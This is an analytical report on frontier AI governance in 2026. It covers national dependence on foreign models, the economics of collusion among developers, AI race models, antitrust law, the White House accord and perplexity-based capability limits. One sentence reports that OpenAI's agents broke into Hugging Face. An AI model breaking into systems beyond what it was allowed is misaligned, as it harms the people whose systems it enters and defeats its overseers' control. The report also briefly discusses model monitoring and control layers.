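Critics drew different lessons from this. Ed Newton-Rex, an AI campaigner, said an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about safety, because he thinks AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

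A legal right to test would help if a company preferred not to share a model, but it would solve only part of the problem. The EU has such a right only for general-purpose models offered on its market. If the US government forbade sharing and British law required it, a developer couldn't sell the model in Britain without breaking one country's law, and would most likely withhold it from British customers. AISI's best protection is probably that developers and American officials find its work useful, which may be one reason the September request lasted only weeks.

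### Four ways to reduce dependence

Governments can train their own models, run open-weight ones, negotiate for guaranteed access, or build data centres. The costs below come mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski. The times are rough estimates, except the one for data centres, which is the EU's target.

| Response | Cost | Time | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Billions of dollars, repeatedly | Years | Imported chips and the money to keep up |
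| Run open-weight models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months | Foreign developers for new versions |
| Negotiate access | Little money, some political concessions | Months or more | The other government keeping its word |
| Build data centres | Billions of dollars each | 5 to 7 years | Imported chips and someone else's models |

**National and joint models.** Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a frontier model will cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Extrapolating from Google's Gemini Ultra gave about $3.8 billion for 2026, so the estimates are uncertain. Even if the lower figures are right, a government would have to pay again for each new generation of models, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion.

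In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a British model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That estimate is plausible for a model that trails the frontier. About every eight months, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability, so matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million two years later, before counting cheaper chips. The British government has instead committed £1.6 billion to AI companies and hardware, aiming to make products that other countries can't do without. That could give Britain bargaining power, but it won't replace a withdrawn model.

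Mistral, Europe's leading developer, was reportedly in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the UK. Sharing makes the cost bearable, but the partners would have to agree on who runs the project and who can withhold the model. Success could also take a long time. Airbus began as a European consortium in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

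**Open-weight models.** A downloaded model is the only one of these protections that a country can have within months and no foreign government can switch off. Storing one is easy, but running it takes suitable hardware. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more memory than a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has. A few such servers could be enough for a ministry, but a national health service would need a data centre.

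In June, a senior AISI official estimated that open-source models were five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Models that far behind are good enough to sort security alerts or review code, but may not be good enough to find new flaws before attackers do.

The supply of new versions is less secure. Many of the best come from China, which could stop their publication, and in July the US government reportedly considered restricting access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) that if Washington asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback. They advise governments to keep their own copies and the machines to run them. A complete loss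 of new versions is less likely because companies elsewhere also publish weights, including Mistral in France and, since it released its Ergo model in December, Amazon in the United States.

**Treaties and contracts.** Woodward and Rogoyski recommend access guarantees between governments, because a company's government may forbid it from providing the access it promised. Such an agreement might require 60 days' notice, published criteria and continued service for hospitals. It would probably still contain an exception for national security, the reason the United States gave in June. It would mainly help by making withdrawal slower and more embarrassing.

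Access to American AI chips can depend on political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. An American rule of January 2025 would have sorted most of the world into tiers, giving 18 allies the best access and capping computing power for a middle tier that included Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before its main requirements took effect, so no fixed rule now sets how much access an ally gets.

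Under a contract, a developer could also put a copy of a closed model on a country's own servers, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. But sending the weights abroad might need an American licence, and the developer would have to trust a foreign government not to leak them.

**Data centres.** Most of the announced money goes here.

| Programme | Budget | Main plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU technology package | €422 billion over ten years, financing unconfirmed | Chips, software and a tripling of data-centre capacity |
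| EU InvestAI | €200 billion target | Four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since 2024, at home and abroad | AI campus and the Falcon open-weight models |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | More than $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts of data centres |

The InvestAI sites together would have at most about 500,000 chips, slightly fewer than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site already has. The EU's target of tripling capacity in five to seven years is also slow compared with the growth in the cost of training a frontier model, which has been about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

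Local data centres keep sensitive data under national law, and chips already installed keep running if relations worsen. But the *Sovereign AI Index* of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that about 70 percent of the national projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually American. It concluded that such projects mostly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. A data centre protects a country from a model ban only if the country also has a model to run there, so spending on data centres makes most sense together with open-weight models.

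### Is the dependence tolerable?

Countries import jet engines and medicines instead of making their own because specialists make them better and more cheaply. Several developers compete to sell AI models, and a country that doesn't train its own can spend the savings on using them well. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points in capability would justify an all-out race. Gahntz argues that Europe's lack of frontier laboratories will stop being a liability if models become cheap and interchangeable, but that otherwise Europe will be left "managing dependence".

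Suppliers that compete with each other can still answer to the same government, which weakens this argument. Citing the same index, Woodward and Rogoyski report that all 50 top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, and that these two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

How much a country should spend to reduce its reliance on foreign AI developers depends on the country's size. Suppose American models are worth €10 billion a year to a country, open-weight models would preserve 80 percent of that value, and the chance of losing the American models for a whole year is 5 percent. Having open-weight models ready as a fallback would cut the expected loss from €500 million a year to €100 million, and the €400 million saved is probably more than the fallback would cost. A national frontier model at €3 billion a year would not be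 worth adding even if the cut-off were certain, because it would save only the €2 billion that the open-weight models could not.

For a group of countries ten times as large, the same frontier model would save €20 billion in a year without American supply, so it would pay for itself if the chance of losing that supply were above 15 percent a year. This assumes that the joint model would match the American ones, which Europe has not yet managed. The calculation also leaves out the value of being harder to threaten. Even if no cut-off ever happens, a country that would lose €2 billion from one can refuse demands that a country facing a €10 billion loss might have to accept.

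## Agreements among the few: safety cooperation and collusion

A small group of developers can negotiate terms more easily than a large one and notice sooner when a member breaks them. Five developers form ten pairs that would have to trust each other, while fifty would form 1,225. A small group can therefore more easily agree to test dangerous models for longer, which protects the public, or to keep prices high, which exploits it. Keeping prices high this way is collusion, an agreement among competitors to restrict competition at their customers' expense. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading American developers publicly supported slowing down, and critics asked whether safety cooperation would turn into collusion.

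### When an agreement holds

Suppose n equal firms agree to charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit, M, in every period. Each gets M/n. A firm that cheats by charging slightly less takes all the customers and earns M, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be the value a firm puts on next period's profit, as a fraction of the same profit now. Staying loyal is worth

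M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n)/(1 − δ)

Cheating is worth M, so a firm stays loyal if (M/n)/(1 − δ) is at least M, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Firms | Lowest δ at which they stay loyal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Cheating on an agreement doubles a firm's profit for one period when there are two firms and multiplies it by ten when there are ten. With ten firms, only very patient ones keep to the agreement.

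A period is the time it takes the other firms to discover the cheating and respond. Suppose firms value a profit one year away at 70 percent of the same profit today. If cheating stays hidden for a year, five firms can't sustain the agreement, because δ is 0.7 and they need at least 0.8. If they would discover it within six months, δ rises to about 0.84 and the agreement holds. Discovery within three months raises δ to about 0.91, which is enough for ten firms. Better monitoring can therefore sustain an agreement among more firms.

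An agreement to slow down is harder to enforce than one on prices. Price-fixers can punish a cheater by cutting their own prices, but a developer that secretly trains a much stronger model may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. If each developer sees a 30 percent chance that someone will take a permanent lead before the next period and leave the rest with nothing, the discount factor δ is at most 0.7, which could still sustain an agreement among three developers but not four.

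Members of a safety agreement would all suffer if the disaster they fear happened, which gives them a reason to keep the agreement that price-fixers lack. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would prefer everyone to be careful but each gains by being a little less careful. They expect more cooperation when developers trust each other, share the gains and lose little if someone else breaks the agreement.

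### Racing with more or fewer teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of what happens without an agreement. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

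A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, teams choose their safety level without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it wins one race in n anyway, and those victories become less safe by x. The gain and the loss balance when e × s/μ = 1/n, so

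s = μ/(n × e)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose full safety. Four choose 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster, and ten choose 0.2, which raises that chance to 80 percent.

The number of teams matters less when skill varies widely (a large μ) or when teams care little who wins (a small e). With up to μ/e teams, all of them choose full safety, so adding a team within that limit does not increase the danger. More teams can reduce the danger if each knows its own capability before choosing how safe to be. A team with capability c among n teams then chooses a safety level of c/(1 + (n − 1)e). More capable teams therefore take more care, and the winner of a larger field is usually more capable. With μ = 1, five teams are safer than two if e is below about 0.09.

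Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in general, the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. An agreement to publish capability figures could therefore do harm if it did not also restrain the developers.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, and that safety always costs speed. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a customer such as a bank may prefer the safer one. Later models that change these assumptions reach different conclusions. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) has teams race over many rounds and copy whatever strategy does well. Teams that ignore safety win when dominance can be reached soon, but in a longer race society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) has teams decide whether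 to enter at all. Only the strongest enter, so the number of teams may stay low without any agreement.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2022) recommends attempting cooperation where few parties are involved, restraint requires little sacrifice and everyone sees a high risk of failure. There are few frontier developers, and by autumn 2026 several of their leaders were saying publicly that the risk was high. But restraint was a large sacrifice for companies that depended on selling the newest model.

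### The call to slow down

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers take longer to align and safeguard their models. It argued that this was needed because progress had sped up sharply since the summer, as AI did more of the work of building AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably.

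Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn price-fixing without asking whether it did any good, and they usually treat agreements to cut output the same way. An agreement among developers to delay new models looks much like an agreement to cut output. Safety is a doubtful defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

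Other kinds of cooperation are legally safer, because courts would weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources. Even so, anyone who wins an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and Lawfare notes that the perception that officials might object can be enough to deter cautious companies. Companies also have less official guidance than before. The competition agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors and asked for comments on possible new ones only in February 2026, according to a submission published by the Mercatus Center.

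Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because under existing law developers can share methods for testing models and each can delay its own training, but a joint timetable for training new models is far riskier legally without an act of Congress.

A waiver could be much narrower than one that lets companies coordinate a slowdown. Lawfare suggests that Congress protect specified kinds of safety collaboration, or copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would have covered only shared threat information. By contrast, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking for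 a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for joint testing, where the main obstacle is legal uncertainty, but not for an agreed pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue and courts don't have to follow an agency's guidelines.

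### The subscribers' lawsuit

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement. Companies may watch each other and independently decide to do the same thing, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone is not enough for such a case to proceed. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Much of what the executives said was addressed at least partly to governments.

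Public statements can still lead to costly lawsuits. In an earlier case, passengers accused four American airlines of using public remarks about "capacity discipline" to signal that they would limit seats. The judge let the case proceed, and two of the airlines paid a total of $60 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

The subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or received less. That looks difficult for September, because Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other four days after the suit. The two companies were apparently not holding back releases or price cuts for each other's benefit. An agreement to slow down models still in development would be harder to detect, since customers can't see what they would otherwise have received.

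### Who gains from a slower pace

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly that immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and federal limits on state laws, all of which the companies have requested, would free them from ordinary law. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company then winning the race proposes it.

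The entry model described earlier shows how the leaders could profit from a slowdown without changing their prices. In its example, five developers each have $4 billion a year left after running costs, just enough to pay for training. If they agree to train half as often and customers keep spending the same amount on models that improve more slowly, each developer spends $2 billion a year on training and keeps the other $2 billion as profit.

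But those profits would attract competitors. If training cost $2 billion a year, the market would support seven developers instead of five. A six-month pause by the leaders would also let many open-weight models catch up. The leaders would keep their extra profit only if something held the others back, such as an expensive licence or a ban on foreign models. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects that this is the aim, and writes that the American companies would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China.

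The critics are therefore more convincing when a slowdown comes with barriers to entry than when only the leaders slow down. Whether the executives sincerely fear their models matters less, because an agreement can reduce a real danger and still make its members richer. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for safety legislation that would not shield the leading companies from competition.

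Supporters of coordination reply that one company's restraint achieves little. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who leads. In the race model, too, a team that becomes more careful alone is more likely to lose to a less careful one. This is a good argument for common rules, but legislation could provide them without giving the companies permission to make their own.

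### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories represented all five large American frontier developers counted earlier and the main supplier of their chips. Amodei (2026), one of the signatories, confirms the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and says it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's outside evaluators.

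webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
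4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. The accord did not set a common pace of development.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to. The president planned to appoint an overseer and a committee of about ten people. Of the outside experts quoted in the same report, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought the accord balanced innovation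 with regulation, while Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself would reduce the harm.

Most of the accord is easy to defend under competition law, because a company that audits itself doesn't restrict anyone's output. The regular meetings are riskier, because competitors who discuss when a model is safe to release can easily end up discussing when each of them plans to release one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one", which a plaintiff might cite as evidence of collusion.

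The president's signature doesn't protect them either. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, with some encouragement from federal officials. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such informal approval gave the companies no immunity.

### A six-week delay and a limit on capability

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. He also proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing.

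Anthropic decided on this six-week delay alone, so the delay raises few antitrust concerns. Its direct effect is also small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7 percent of the six weeks. If all the leading developers had waited six weeks, the effect could have been much larger, though still limited by their other research and by progress in China.

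The estimate covers only the delay, not how far other companies will copy it. For that, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, so competitors adopt them too. He reports that other companies became more interested in a practice after a few recruits told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. This is plausible for outside evaluators, which cost little compared with training. It is less likely to work for a delay, because competitors gain by continuing while another company waits.

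On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Because the developers are competitors, the agreement would need a measure that all of them can check.

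OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of one half and one eighth to two tokens, its perplexity on them is √(2 × 8) = 4. It is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would be a perplexity that no model could go below without approval.

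Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, objected on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This method, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, can make it much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. But Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

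His objections are serious because an agreement lasts only if members can detect cheating. Developers usually want good test scores, but under this limit a developer near the threshold would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was. Perplexity also depends on the text and on how each developer divides it into tokens, so the members would need a common unit and a test text that none of them had seen. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning alongside tests of dangerous abilities, with evaluators inside each company checking how it was measured.

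### Signs of a protective agreement

An agreement looks more protective if government officials can reject its terms and punish members who break them. Similarly, when a state government lets companies restrict competition, American courts require the state to supervise them actively. The White House accord does poorly by this standard. Amodei's proposed legislation would do better, as long as the enforcing agency had staff who could challenge the developers' evidence. OpenAI's limits would need the same supervision, because otherwise the companies with the most to gain from a limit would also decide when to lift it.

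Published terms let customers, smaller developers and courts see what the companies have promised. The accord's terms are public, although they are vague and the discussions at its follow-up meetings may stay private. The November proposals were also public, but a proposal is easier to publish than the working details of an agreement. Only the test questions would need to stay secret, as with the government's classified test.

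None of the three proposals sets prices. That is essential, but developers can also harm customers by agreeing on release dates, dividing up customers or limiting how much computing they sell. A delay that ends when a developer passes a safety test is much easier to justify than one that lasts until everyone is ready, because a careful developer can still overtake a careless one. OpenAI's proposal has this advantage as written, since a developer could pass a limit by showing that its safeguards were adequate, but it would lose the advantage if competitors could veto the evidence.

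Critics fear that the leading companies want shelter from competition, and openness to new members matters most for that concern. Any company can adopt the accord's four layers, but the participating companies will meet to update the standards. A new developer should be able to join on the same terms, vote on changes and get its models tested as quickly as OpenAI's. The second step of Amodei's plan is limited to democratic countries, so it leaves out the Chinese developers, which could gain most while the others wait. Admitting them would reduce leakage, but five American companies with auditors in their industry are easier to monitor than ten companies under two rival governments.
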